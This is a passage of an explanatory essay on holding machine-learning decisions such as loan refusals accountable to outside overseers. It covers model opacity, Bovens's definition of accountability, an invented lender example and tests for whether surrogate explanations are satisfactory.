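# Accountability of Machine Learning Decisions to an Outside Overseer

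## Learned decisions and why outsiders cannot read them

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. The rule is called a model. Banks use models to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to rank job applicants, and courts in the United States use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. People disadvantaged by these decisions often want to know why, and some legal systems entitle them to an explanation.

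That entitlement is one form of accountability, a relationship in which an actor explains and justifies its conduct to an overseer. The actor is the person or organisation that must answer for a decision, and the overseer is an outside person or body that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. Learned models strain this relationship because the overseer usually cannot read the rule a model has learned. The model is a black box to the overseer, who can see its outputs but not how it produces them. Researchers often respond by building a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the black box's outputs and used to explain them. Whether such an explanation should satisfy an overseer is disputed, and the dispute depends a good deal on what a learned rule is and why outsiders cannot read it.

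### How a model learns a rule

A lender that wants to predict repayment starts with records of its past loans, which include facts from each application, such as the borrower's income, and how each loan ended. Each fact given to the model is a feature, and the predicted probability of repayment is the output. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020), a study of algorithms in public administration, describes learning as discovering a mapping from inputs to outputs. In this account, the algorithm uses past data to determine which features matter and how much, then applies the result to new cases.

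Logistic regression, an old and still common type of model, shows the mechanics. It works in log-odds. The odds of repayment are the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so an even chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. In the notation of Google's *Logistic regression*, a lesson in its machine learning course, the log-odds z are

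z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one feature for one applicant, each w is the weight of that feature, and b is a constant, the bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice. A second formula, the sigmoid function, turns log-odds into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training finds the weights. The program starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the outcome of every old loan, measures how far its predictions are from the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error. It repeats these steps until further adjustments barely reduce the error.

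Suppose training has produced a bias of −2, a weight of 0.1 for each thousand of yearly income and a weight of −1 for each missed payment. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed one payment gets log-odds of −2 + 4 − 1 = 1, which is a probability of 0.731. Without the missed payment, the log-odds would be 2. Google's conversion table lists probabilities of 0.50, 0.731, 0.881 and 0.952 for log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so going from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 raises it by only 7. Because a feature with a constant effect on the log-odds can have a varying effect on the probability, anyone who gives a number for "the effect of a missed payment" needs to state which scale it is on.

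This procedure does not check whether a feature is a good reason for lending. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, describes a credit model that learns a correlation between the quality of borrowers' clothes and their income. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll argues that a lender checking its model properly should reject the correlation. The lender can do so only if it finds out that the model uses clothing.

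Commercial models are much larger than the two-feature example. Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, used 23 variables in its personal loan model at the end of 2014 and over 2,500 at the end of 2024. The variables cover credit history, employment, education, bank transactions and the applicant's interactions with the application form. By the end of 2024 the model had trained on nearly 82 million repayment events, and Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 puts the total above 100 million a year later. Upstart's early models centred on logistic regression. The newer ones include neural networks, which pass the features through successive layers of simple units, and gradient boosting, which usually adds together many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

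### How a score becomes a decision

To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the lender approves the loan. The applicant who scored 0.731 gets the loan if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.8. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against assuming that 0.5 is the natural threshold, since one kind of mistake may be far worse than the other. A lender can approve someone who defaults or refuse someone who would have repaid, and raising the threshold makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore choosing who bears the harm from errors, and that choice cannot be derived from the training data.

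The lender can also notice one of these mistakes more easily than the other. A default shows up in its accounts, but a refused applicant who would have repaid usually leaves no record there. At the end of 2025, Upstart filled part of this gap by linking data on its past applicants to similar loans they had taken elsewhere. It reported that accuracy improved more than 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won as on the rest of its business. This suggests that a model trained only on a lender's own borrowers can be quite wrong about the people it turns away, and that a complaint from one of them may be the first sign of the error.

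A model often works alongside other rules. Upstart's partner banks set "hard" criteria, such as a minimum credit score or a maximum ratio of debt to income, and Upstart applies these before any information reaches its underwriting models. Most denials on its platform come from the hard criteria. An applicant who blames the algorithm for a refusal may be wrong, so an overseer has to establish early on which part of the process produced the result. People may also have little involvement in individual cases. Upstart (2026) reports that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side.

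### Secrecy and complexity

Two things can prevent outsiders from reading a learned rule, and they call for different remedies. The owner may keep the rule secret, or the rule may be too complex to follow even when it is disclosed. Busuioc distinguishes these as proprietary and technical black boxes, and notes that even a small decision tree that anyone could follow becomes a black box if a company treats it as a trade secret.

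COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts, is the standard example of secrecy. Its maker did not disclose the method even after the news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of bias against black defendants. ProPublica's journalists never saw the source code, and based the accusation on a comparison of particular people's scores with what those people went on to do. The company replied that ProPublica had used the wrong standard of fairness, and outsiders had to conduct the whole argument from the tool's results.

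SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, used to keep its scoring formula secret. According to PwC Legal, the old scores were calculated from about 250 data points. The new score has twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, and the total falls between 100 and 999. A person with no defaults or similar payment disruptions gets 264 points for that alone. People can work out their own score without statistical training, which SCHUFA attributes to simplification, including the cut in the number of criteria. Publishing the old formula would have ended the secrecy, but most readers would still have had to make sense of about 250 data points.

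People can still dispute a score even when anyone can calculate it by adding up points. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected reports from people whose rating had dropped under the new score although their finances had not changed. One of them, in March 2026, called the drop neither transparent nor justified. A table of points shows how a score came about but not whether the points are fair, so it cannot settle whether a drop is justified.

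Complexity is a harder obstacle to remove. Busuioc gives the example of a neural network that recognises cats. Its first layer may respond to edges and simple gradients, the next to combinations of these, and later layers to combinations of combinations. A network can have hundreds of layers and millions of weights, and its intermediate quantities need not match anything recognisable, even to the engineers who built it. Large numbers of ordinary features also make a model hard to interpret, because their effects depend on one another. Upstart's 2,500 variables form a little over three million pairs, and any pair could matter in a way that neither variable does alone. A missed payment always lowers the log-odds by 1 in the logistic regression above, but in a boosted or layered model it might count heavily for one applicant and not at all for the next, so there is no single weight to read off.

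Secrecy and complexity can also keep the actor from understanding the decisions it makes with a system. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. Systems from outside suppliers made up 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and for such systems 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that in the regulators' previous survey, nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records participants' view that the traditional emphasis on how a model's inputs map to its outputs was no longer tenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex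 models. Several participants wanted more weight on testing and monitoring. A bank that only partly understands its system must still answer for its refusals, although it may know little more about them than the applicant does.

Kroll disputes that any system is necessarily inscrutable. A system's makers had a purpose, made design choices and at some point judged it fit for use, and they can disclose all of that. Anyone can also study its inputs, outputs and consequences. Kroll argues that when a system remains opaque, somebody with power over it has chosen to leave it so, and he points to aviation, where very complex systems still come with firm safety guarantees. He is right about responsibility. Upstart moved from logistic regression to neural networks because it wanted accuracy, and a company that gives up interpretability for accuracy cannot then use complexity as an excuse. But Kroll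 concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are, in general, difficult to understand, and he does not think explaining individual decisions is the solution. He recommends disclosing the assumptions and tests behind the system as a whole, which would help a regulator considerably but tell an applicant much less about what counted against her.

### Query access and white-box access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what access its owner grants. Query access allows the outsider only to submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access allows the outsider to inspect the model's weights and internal computation. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call query access "black-box access" in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They place degrees of "grey-box" access between the two, in which the auditor sees some internal quantities and not others. They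 use a separate category, outside-the-box access, for material about the model: documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

Papers differ on whether white-box access includes the training data and the training pipeline. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats them as separate, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes them. A regulator offered "white-box access" by a company would benefit from asking which meaning the company intends.

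In practice, outsiders can query a model, but usually only insiders can inspect its weights. *AI Forensics* describes the typical investigator with only black-box access as an external regulator called in after something has gone wrong, and the typical investigator with white-box access as the model's owner. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds the same division between external researchers and internal teams. It adds that competition is making many companies more secretive about their data and designs, though some publish their models at least in part. The person affected by a decision commonly can't even query the model. A loan applicant sees only the output for her own application and cannot resubmit it with a different income to see whether the output changes.

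White-box access lets an overseer see the model's internals but doesn't make them less complex. Query access leaves the internals both hidden and complex, though it lets the overseer run experiments. The number of possible inputs soon limits these experiments, since a model with only twenty yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs.

### A lender with 1,000 applicants

With a small invented case, a reader can check any explanation against the truth. A lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 earn at least 30,000 a year and 400 earn less. One in ten applicants in every income group moved house in the past year. The lender's model approves those who earn at least 30,000 and did not move in the past year, and refuses everyone else.

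| Yearly income | Moved in the past year | Applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30,000 | No | 540 | Approve |
| At least 30,000 | Yes | 60 | Refuse |
| Under 30,000 | No | 360 | Refuse |
| Under 30,000 | Yes | 40 | Refuse |

The model therefore approves 540 applicants and refuses 460. Moving house affects the decision only for applicants who earn enough, since the model refuses all the others.

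Unlike the reader, the outsider does not know this rule and cannot tell from the word "refuse" whether it uses two features or 2,500. Ana earns 34,000, has just moved, and is one of the 60 applicants in the second row. The reader can see that she was refused because she had moved, since with the same income and no move she would have been among the 540.

If Ana or a regulator asks why the lender turned her down, the model returns only "refuse", so the explanation has to come from something other than the model.

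## Accountability as a duty to answer to someone outside

The lender may have a duty to explain to Ana why its model refused her, even if the model cannot produce an explanation. Whether it does depends on its relationship to whoever is asking. The usual definition of that relationship comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the institutions of the European Union. By then, scholars and politicians were using "accountability" for nearly any good quality in government, including efficiency, integrity and courtesy, which made it hard to establish whether a given agency was accountable. Bovens narrowed the word to a relationship in which an actor is obliged to answer to a forum, his term for the overseer, and may face consequences.

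Bovens's definition fits a private lender, although he had public authorities in mind, because it does not require delegation. A parliament can question ministers because it delegated power to them, but courts also call people to account who never acted on the courts' behalf. Nobody delegated power to the lender, but its obligation can come from a statute, a contract or its own undertaking.

### What the definition requires

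Bovens uses the definition as a yes-or-no test: a relationship counts as accountability only if it has all the parts. How well an accountability relationship works is a separate question, and a matter of degree.

The actor and the overseer can each be a person or an organisation. The overseer might be a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must feel obliged to answer to the overseer. This obligation can be legal or informal, or an organisation can take it on by agreeing to a voluntary audit. A lender has no such obligation if it discusses its methods only when it chooses.

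The actor then has to tell the overseer what it did and, particularly when something has gone wrong, explain and justify it. An explanation describes how the outcome came about, and a justification gives a reason it was right or permitted. The lender explains refusing Ana a loan by saying it turns down anyone who has moved in the past year. To justify the refusal, it has to show that a recent move is a good and lawful reason to withhold a loan. It must also give its answer to a particular overseer, so a web page about responsible lending does not count.

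The overseer must be able to challenge both the information and the conduct, since otherwise the actor could give its account without answering any questions. The overseer also needs a standard to judge by. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists standards as one of five elements that must all be present. Different overseers bring different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, the lender could satisfy a banking regulator that checks how well the model predicts defaults, but still lose in court if refusing Ana broke the law.

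The standard does not have to be an exact rule set beforehand. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, argues that people who cannot agree on a definition of fairness may still agree on a process for settling particular cases. An overseer can then sort acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones after they are made. This is especially useful with learned models, because nobody wrote the rule down in advance, so nobody had a chance to debate it.

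Finally, the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers this possibility essential because it separates holding someone to account from merely receiving information, even if no consequences follow. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude overseers such as ombudsmen, many of whom cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. A consequence can be a fine, a veto over the decision, bad publicity or a reward.

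### Ana's refusal, step by step

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, arranges these parts in a sequence and adds a step at each end. The sequence starts when someone delegates a task to an AI system, and it finishes with updates to that system. Ana's case might go like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Delegation | The lender builds the model and lets it decide on loan applications. |
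| Request | Ana complains, and a regulator asks the lender why it refused her. |
| Response | The lender replies that she had recently moved, and that recent movers defaulted more often in its records. |
| Debate | The regulator asks whether this holds for people who earn at least 30,000. The lender says it has too few cases to tell. |
| Judgment | The regulator finds that the lender lacks adequate evidence for refusing people like Ana. |
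| Sanction | The regulator fines the lender and orders it to reconsider the 60 applicants who earned enough but had moved. |
| Updates | The lender retrains the model without that feature. It now approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants instead of 540. |

The process can also go backwards or skip ahead. An overseer who cannot reach a judgment may return to the debate or ask for more data, and a lender may change its model as soon as someone asks an awkward question.

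Kun separates updates from sanctions because he thinks accountability is meant to improve future behaviour, with punishment and reward as tools for doing so. The separation is useful here because the lender could pay the fine and give Ana her loan but leave the rule in place, and the next person to move house would get the same refusal.

Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He also notes Lindberg's narrower view from 2013, that accountability includes sanctions only for failing to answer or answering inadequately. On that view, a fine for ignoring the regulator's questions would be part of accountability, but a fine for a bad lending rule would not. The broader view seems better for Ana's purposes, because on Lindberg's view a lender that answered every question fully and changed nothing would have done all that accountability requires.

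Overseers often leave out the debate. Kun's example of accountability done well is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job candidates for employers. The company tested its models against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If employers took 50% of the men who applied, for instance, they would have to take at least 40% of the women. The auditors checked, among other things, whether pymetrics had implemented this test correctly and whether it had misused demographic data in training. The company's staff helped them with the code, but the auditors reached their judgment without debating it with the company. The only sanction was publication, and pymetrics, which passed, had 30 days to fix any faults first. The audit went through most of the steps, but it examined how groups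 were treated, and a rejected candidate could not have learned from it what had counted against her.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and auditability

Each of these four words names something that can exist where nobody has to answer to anyone, though people often use them to mean accountability. Responsibility, for example, can be just a duty, and Kroll gives the case of a judge's duty to instruct the jury before it deliberates. That duty alone does not make the judge answer to anyone in particular. The judge becomes accountable when, say, a higher court can review what the judge did.

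Liability is a debt to someone who has suffered harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes liable parties, who step forward to compensate, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer. Kroll illustrates the difference with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself soon after launch in June 1996 because its software could not fit a large number into a small format. The European Space Agency was clearly liable for the direct losses of about $370 million. But no individual or team had to answer directly for the failure, because programmers, designers, testers and managers had each concentrated on their own part of the project. The agency did change its engineering practices afterwards, so this is not a pure case of liability without accountability. A purer case would be a lender that sends Ana a cheque on condition that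 she stops asking why it refused her.

Transparency makes information available without requiring anyone to examine it. SCHUFA's published table of points does not by itself oblige the bureau to defend the points it assigns to each criterion. People can also know a rule without being able to see how it was applied. Everybody understands how a lottery works, but Kroll points out that an operator with a computer can run the draw millions of times and announce the result they prefer.

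A system is auditable if it leaves records good enough for someone to check what it did. A lender might keep every application, score and model version for ten years. But if nobody with the power to act on those records reads them, the lender is still not accountable to anyone.

Some computer scientists define accountability as something close to auditability. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) defines it as the ability to determine whether an AI system is behaving as promised. Engineers can test for this, and a government body, a watchdog or the company itself may run the test. Suppose the lender promised that fewer than 3% of its loans would default, and its records show that it kept that promise. The model is then behaving as promised when it refuses Ana, and under this definition nobody owes her an explanation.

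Kim and Doshi-Velez hold that the public and its representatives, not technologists, should decide what a system has to achieve. But their definition of accountability excludes that decision, while under Bovens's definition a regulator can make a lender defend its target as well as meet it. Kroll makes the same distinction between whether a system follows the rules people set for it and whether those rules are the right ones. Testing can settle much of the first question, and so give an overseer much of its evidence, but the second requires someone who can be made to justify the rules.

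### Who has to answer

Busuioc argues that even when a model produces a refusal, responsibility stays with the people and organisations that supply, buy and use the model, because algorithms are not conscious. She also argues that a public body cannot outsource its duty to give reasons. If an employee makes the final decision after seeing a model's score, the organisation has to account for both the score and how she used it.

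Kroll also says that only a moral agent can answer for a decision, and he counts companies as moral agents. Their ability to respond to consequences explains this better than consciousness alone could, because companies are not conscious. A company has money to lose and managers who can change what it does, whereas someone else would have to pay a fine imposed on a credit model.

This difficulty remains with more independent systems. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes AI agents, programs that pursue open-ended goals with little human intervention, as actors whose behaviour people may no longer fully control. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) considers whether such agents could give accounts, demand them from others and improve as a result. *Follow the Norm* (2026) already describes a language model as a "proxy actor". An agent might well manage the requests, responses and updates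 in Kun's sequence, but somebody else still has to bear the consequences.

Even when everyone agrees that people must answer for a decision, it can be hard to identify the right people. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, called this the problem of many hands, and Cooper and colleagues find that machine learning has made it worse. One group defines the task and another collects the data. Others choose a type of model, train it, select the best version and monitor it in use, often starting from general-purpose software or pretrained models that another company built. In Ana's case, a data broker may have supplied the record of her move, a contractor may have included it as a feature, and a manager may have approved the model because its overall accuracy was high, so each can sincerely say that someone else made the important decision.

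Nissenbaum identified three other barriers to accountability. Developers excuse faults as bugs that nobody could have avoided, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Machine learning makes the first excuse more plausible, since statistical predictions are bound to be wrong sometimes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time. Its makers can attribute any missed tumour to the expected 6% error rate as if it were unavoidable, even though people decided that rate was acceptable.

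Cooper and colleagues accuse the maker of COMPAS of a similar evasion, because it answered the charge of racial bias by pointing out that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. This is a little harsh, since researchers have found, as Busuioc reports, that a risk score cannot satisfy both of the definitions in dispute. But the company still chose which definition to satisfy, and it owes a justification for that choice.

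Bovens describes four ways for an overseer to deal with many hands. It can hold to account the organisation as a single actor, the person at the top on behalf of everyone below, any one member on behalf of the whole, or each person for their own contribution. The last is the fairest to employees, but the overseer has to know who did what. Ana does not know, so it makes sense for her to treat the lender as one actor and let it assign blame internally. Cooper and colleagues favour a comparable rule for compensation, strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it, with no need to prove fault. Otherwise, they argue, victims are left to bear the harm as bad luck.

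Holding the organisation to account works only if it can get the information it needs to answer. The Houston school district used a supplier's secret software to score teachers by their pupils' progress in standardised tests, and relied on the scores when it dismissed teachers or raised their pay. According to Kun, neither the teachers nor the district could learn how the software reached its results. It took about a decade for the teachers to win in court and for the district to stop using the software. A lender that buys its model could end up in the same position unless its contract requires the supplier to answer its questions.

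Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explaining a decision afterwards may shift blame from a system's designers to the algorithm and to the person affected. People blame others for acting on bad reasons, so an algorithm that appears to give reasons can seem blameworthy. An explanation can also suggest that the affected person was in control. If the lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan had she not moved, the refusal begins to look like a result of her own choice, even though the designers decide what the explanation contains.

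Lima and colleagues base this argument on earlier studies, not an experiment of their own. The claim about blaming the algorithm is the weaker part, because the evidence they cite is that people blame algorithms for harm whether or not the algorithms give explanations. It remains unclear how much an explanation adds. A lender could avoid some of the problem by telling Ana "We refuse people who have recently moved, because they default more often" instead of "Your recent move lowered your score." Unlike the second wording, the first identifies who is refusing her and makes a claim she can challenge.

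### Why the overseer has to be an outsider

Bovens's definition allows the overseer to be a superior inside the organisation, and Kun gives a manager's review of developers as an example. Busuioc, however, describes accountability as owed to an external authority, and decisions like Ana's show why. The lender holds nearly all the information about the refusal and has an interest in the verdict. If it concludes that it wrongly turned away 60 people, it may have to compensate them and rebuild its model. Busuioc sees the same conflict of interest among suppliers, who risk money and reputation by reporting that their systems malfunction.

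An outsider has no such stake but usually knows much less. Kroll warns that a review is not oversight if the party under review can fake compliance. An independent overseer therefore needs the power to demand information and some way to check it, or it will see only what the lender chooses to show. Power over the actor also matters. Kun finds an early example in Magna Carta, which in 1215 let the English barons elect 25 barons to guard the liberties the king had granted. Any four of the 25 could bring the king a complaint and demand redress, and the 25 could enforce it by military force.

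Suppose instead that the lender reviews itself. Ana complains, and the complaints department questions the credit team, finds the refusal unjustified and makes the team change the model. The credit team has answered to the complaints department in every way Bovens's definition requires. But the lender as a whole has answered to nobody, because actor and overseer are the same organisation. If the department had upheld the refusal, the matter would have ended there. Internal review can correct mistakes quickly, and a lender probably needs it to prepare a decent answer for an outsider. On its own, though, it only makes employees accountable to their employer. It can also become what Kun, following other researchers, calls audit-washing, in which powerful organisations use audits to create an impression of accountability.

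A regulator that can demand answers but not impose penalties is harder to classify. Suppose it can make the lender explain why it refused Ana and can declare the refusal unjustified, but cannot fine the lender or overturn the decision. Bovens allows the consequences to come from someone other than the overseer. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, often report to a minister or a parliament that can act on their findings, which he calls diagonal accountability. The lender is therefore accountable if a ministry or court can penalise it based on the regulator's finding.

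Publication may also be enough, as it was for pymetrics, if the actor has something to lose. A company that sells fair hiring software clearly does. A lender may have less to lose, because the people its refusals anger most are applicants it has already rejected, who cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. If the regulator has to keep its findings confidential and nobody else can act on them, the lender is only supplying information.

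## What counts as a satisfactory answer

The regulator in Ana's case judged the lender on one reply, that it refused her because she had recently moved. The reader can confirm from the table of applicants that this was true. A lender whose model has 2,500 variables has no such table, and would probably take its reply from a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate had wrongly given Ana's income as the reason. Income is an ordinary, lawful reason to refuse a loan, so the regulator might well have closed the case. That would have been sensible if the reply had been true, but the lender would have gone on refusing people because they had recently moved.

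The example illustrates a general argument:

1. An overseer must be able to question an accountable decision from outside.
2. A black box returns an output without reasons, so the actor uses a surrogate to supply them.
3. The overseer judges the decision by the reasons it receives.
4. If those reasons are false, beside the point or unusable, the overseer's judgment is not about the decision the actor made.
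5. The surrogate's answer therefore has to meet a standard, and the overseer has to be able to apply that standard.

Every step is open to objection, though some of the objections do much more damage than others.

### When someone owes an explanation

Nobody can explain everything, so the demand that outsiders be able to question decisions needs limits. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to another doctor might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They find that people generally expect an explanation under three conditions:

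- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- Knowing that it was a mistake would be of some use, for example in compensating the victim or deciding better next time.
- There is some reason to suspect a mistake, such as a forbidden input, a baffling outcome or a decision-maker with a motive to cheat.

These conditions come in degrees. Strong suspicion can justify questions about a minor harm, and less suspicion is needed when a harm is serious and someone could easily put it right.

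Ana's refusal meets the first two conditions, but the requirement of suspicion is hard for her to meet. She sees only the word "refuse", so she would need an explanation to find out whether there was anything to suspect. Robbins (2019) raises the same difficulty in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* when he asks how a person wrongly denied a loan would know to demand an explanation. American law has a partial remedy. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in areas such as employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain itself. That helps groups whose treatment somebody already measures, which probably doesn't include people who have recently moved house. Explanations take effort to produce, which is a good reason to exempt trivial decisions, but the overseer should need little suspicion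 to ask for one about a loan or a job.

### Objections to the other steps

The argument is weakest in claiming that a surrogate has to supply the reasons. A lender could instead use an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow. Robbins even argues that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. An overseer with query access can also get some answers without a surrogate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest testing whether race affected a loan decision by resubmitting the application with only the race changed. Using a surrogate is therefore often a choice, and the argument applies only to actors who make that choice.

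Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object that the explanations produced by surrogates and similar methods are not unique, not sincere and made only after the decision. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" because an explanation can look like the reason for a decision without having played any part in it. Their objection shows that an overseer cannot trust an explanation merely because a standard method produced it. It does not show that such explanations are always false, since a surrogate might correctly identify Ana's move as the reason the model refused her.

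One objection is that overseers can also use evidence other than the actor's answer, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. This objection is fairly strong for a regulator, which can compare thousands of decisions, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that statistics cannot assign blame for a particular decision. Ana has only one refusal and one letter about it, so the answer is almost all the evidence she has.

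A false answer can also lead to a correct verdict by luck. If the regulator were told that income was the problem, it might still find against the lender, but it would probably order the wrong remedy. If it made the lender lower its income limit to 25,000, some of the 360 people who earn too little and have not moved would get loans, but Ana and the other 59 people in her position would still be refused. A more serious version of this objection, which is answered more fully below, is that overseers should care whether a decision was justified, not what caused it.

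Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that explanations people can use to defend themselves must be reliable and open to independent checking. They contend that these requirements conflict with accuracy when nobody can say in advance what makes a decision good, whether the decision-maker is a human or an AI. If they are right, demanding such explanations will sometimes make decisions worse, which is a reason to demand fewer explanations but not to accept unreliable ones.

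### Four tests

An answer is satisfactory if it is true of the black box, answers the question asked, is usable by the person who asked, and is open to checking. The tests are separate, because the lender could give Ana an answer that fails any one of them:

| Answer | Test it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your income was too low." | True of the black box | The model would refuse her at any income, because she has moved. |
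| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | Answers the question | It restates the refusal. |
| The model's complete source code | Usable by the asker | The reason is in the code, but Ana cannot find it. |
| "You would have got the loan if you had not moved," from a lender that has deleted the model | Open to checking | Nobody can rerun her application without the move. |

The overseer has to know exactly what was asked to judge whether an answer fits. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened instead of certain alternatives. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of leaving it alone. On this account, a complete question has a topic (the fact to explain), a set of alternatives, and a relevance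 relation, which determines what kind of reason would count as an answer. Ana may want to know why the lender refused her when it approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year when it approved her last year. The same sentence can express both questions, but each could need a different answer.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions that explanations answer in law: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases got different decisions or two different-looking cases got the same one. Ana's move answers all three. It was the main factor, she would have got the loan without it, and it separates her from a neighbour who earns 34,000 and did not move.

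For the 40 applicants who earn under 30,000 and have also moved, either fact alone is enough for the model to refuse the loan. If asked about each factor separately, the lender could truthfully tell one of these applicants that changing it would have made no difference, and she might conclude that neither mattered. In fact both mattered, and she would have needed to change both to get the loan. An overseer that asks only about single changes can therefore miss a rule that counts against the applicant in two ways.

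When an explanation claims that a change would have altered the decision, the overseer needs to know whether the black box really behaves that way. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call this match between explanation and black box counterfactual faithfulness, and they expect it to hold only for related cases. An explanation of a frail, elderly patient's treatment should also apply to a slightly less frail patient, but not necessarily to a young cancer patient. Similarly, "you would have got the loan if you had not moved" should hold for someone who earns 36,000, although it is false for someone who earns 20,000. Fidelity is a more general measure of how closely a surrogate matches the black box on a stated set of cases.

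How usable an explanation is depends on who is asking and why. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes research in which lawyers received passages of text with markings on the fragments that had most influenced an AI classifier. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret the markings. An engineer looking for a bug might have found the same output very helpful.

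An overseer wants answers that are both true and checkable, so the two properties are easy to confuse. If an answer is true but no outsider can confirm it, the overseer has only the actor's word, whereas the overseer will find out if an easily checked answer is false.

### Satisfied people and satisfactory answers

An explanation can satisfy people even if it fails these tests. In 2026, UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported a study in which 859 British adults imagined losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence in the process averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention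 to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers attribute the rise in trust mainly to a feeling of fair treatment. Respect was the strongest driver and accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Courts have good reason to show respect to people who lose, but the reported comparison is between kinds of explanation, not between sound and unsound rulings. Fewer appeals save everyone time when the ruling is right, but they also mean that some people accept a wrong ruling and give up the remedy that accountability is supposed to provide. Participants only imagined the case, and people facing a real judgment may be harder to placate.

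How people feel about a decision also depends heavily on whether they got what they wanted. Pfeuffer describes an online experiment in which 929 participants assessed AI systems that allocated resources, with varying outcomes and degrees of transparency. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether people found the system fair and trusted it. An actor that judges its explanations by how satisfied people are may therefore be measuring mostly how often its decisions favour them.

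Other experiments come closer to testing whether explanations help people judge well. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with advice from an AI. In one phase, they had crucial information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so. They still agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if reasons made people more discerning, and extensive reasoning did not make participants more cautious than brief reasoning did.

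A study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), distinguished trust from appropriate trust, which is trust that matches how well the system performs. In the first of two user studies, one explanation format raised the trust participants reported. No format improved any measure of appropriate trust in either study, compared with giving no explanation. Ana might likewise leave the lender's office feeling that someone had listened to her, even if the explanation she received was entirely wrong.

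### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

Even a true explanation may leave out what people most want to know. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, observe that people see a decision-making system as expressing the intentions and values of the institution that uses it, so they ask why an outcome came about as well as how the system produced it. In van Fraassen's terms, the relevance relation has changed, because Ana now wants a reason that counts in favour of refusing her, not just a cause.

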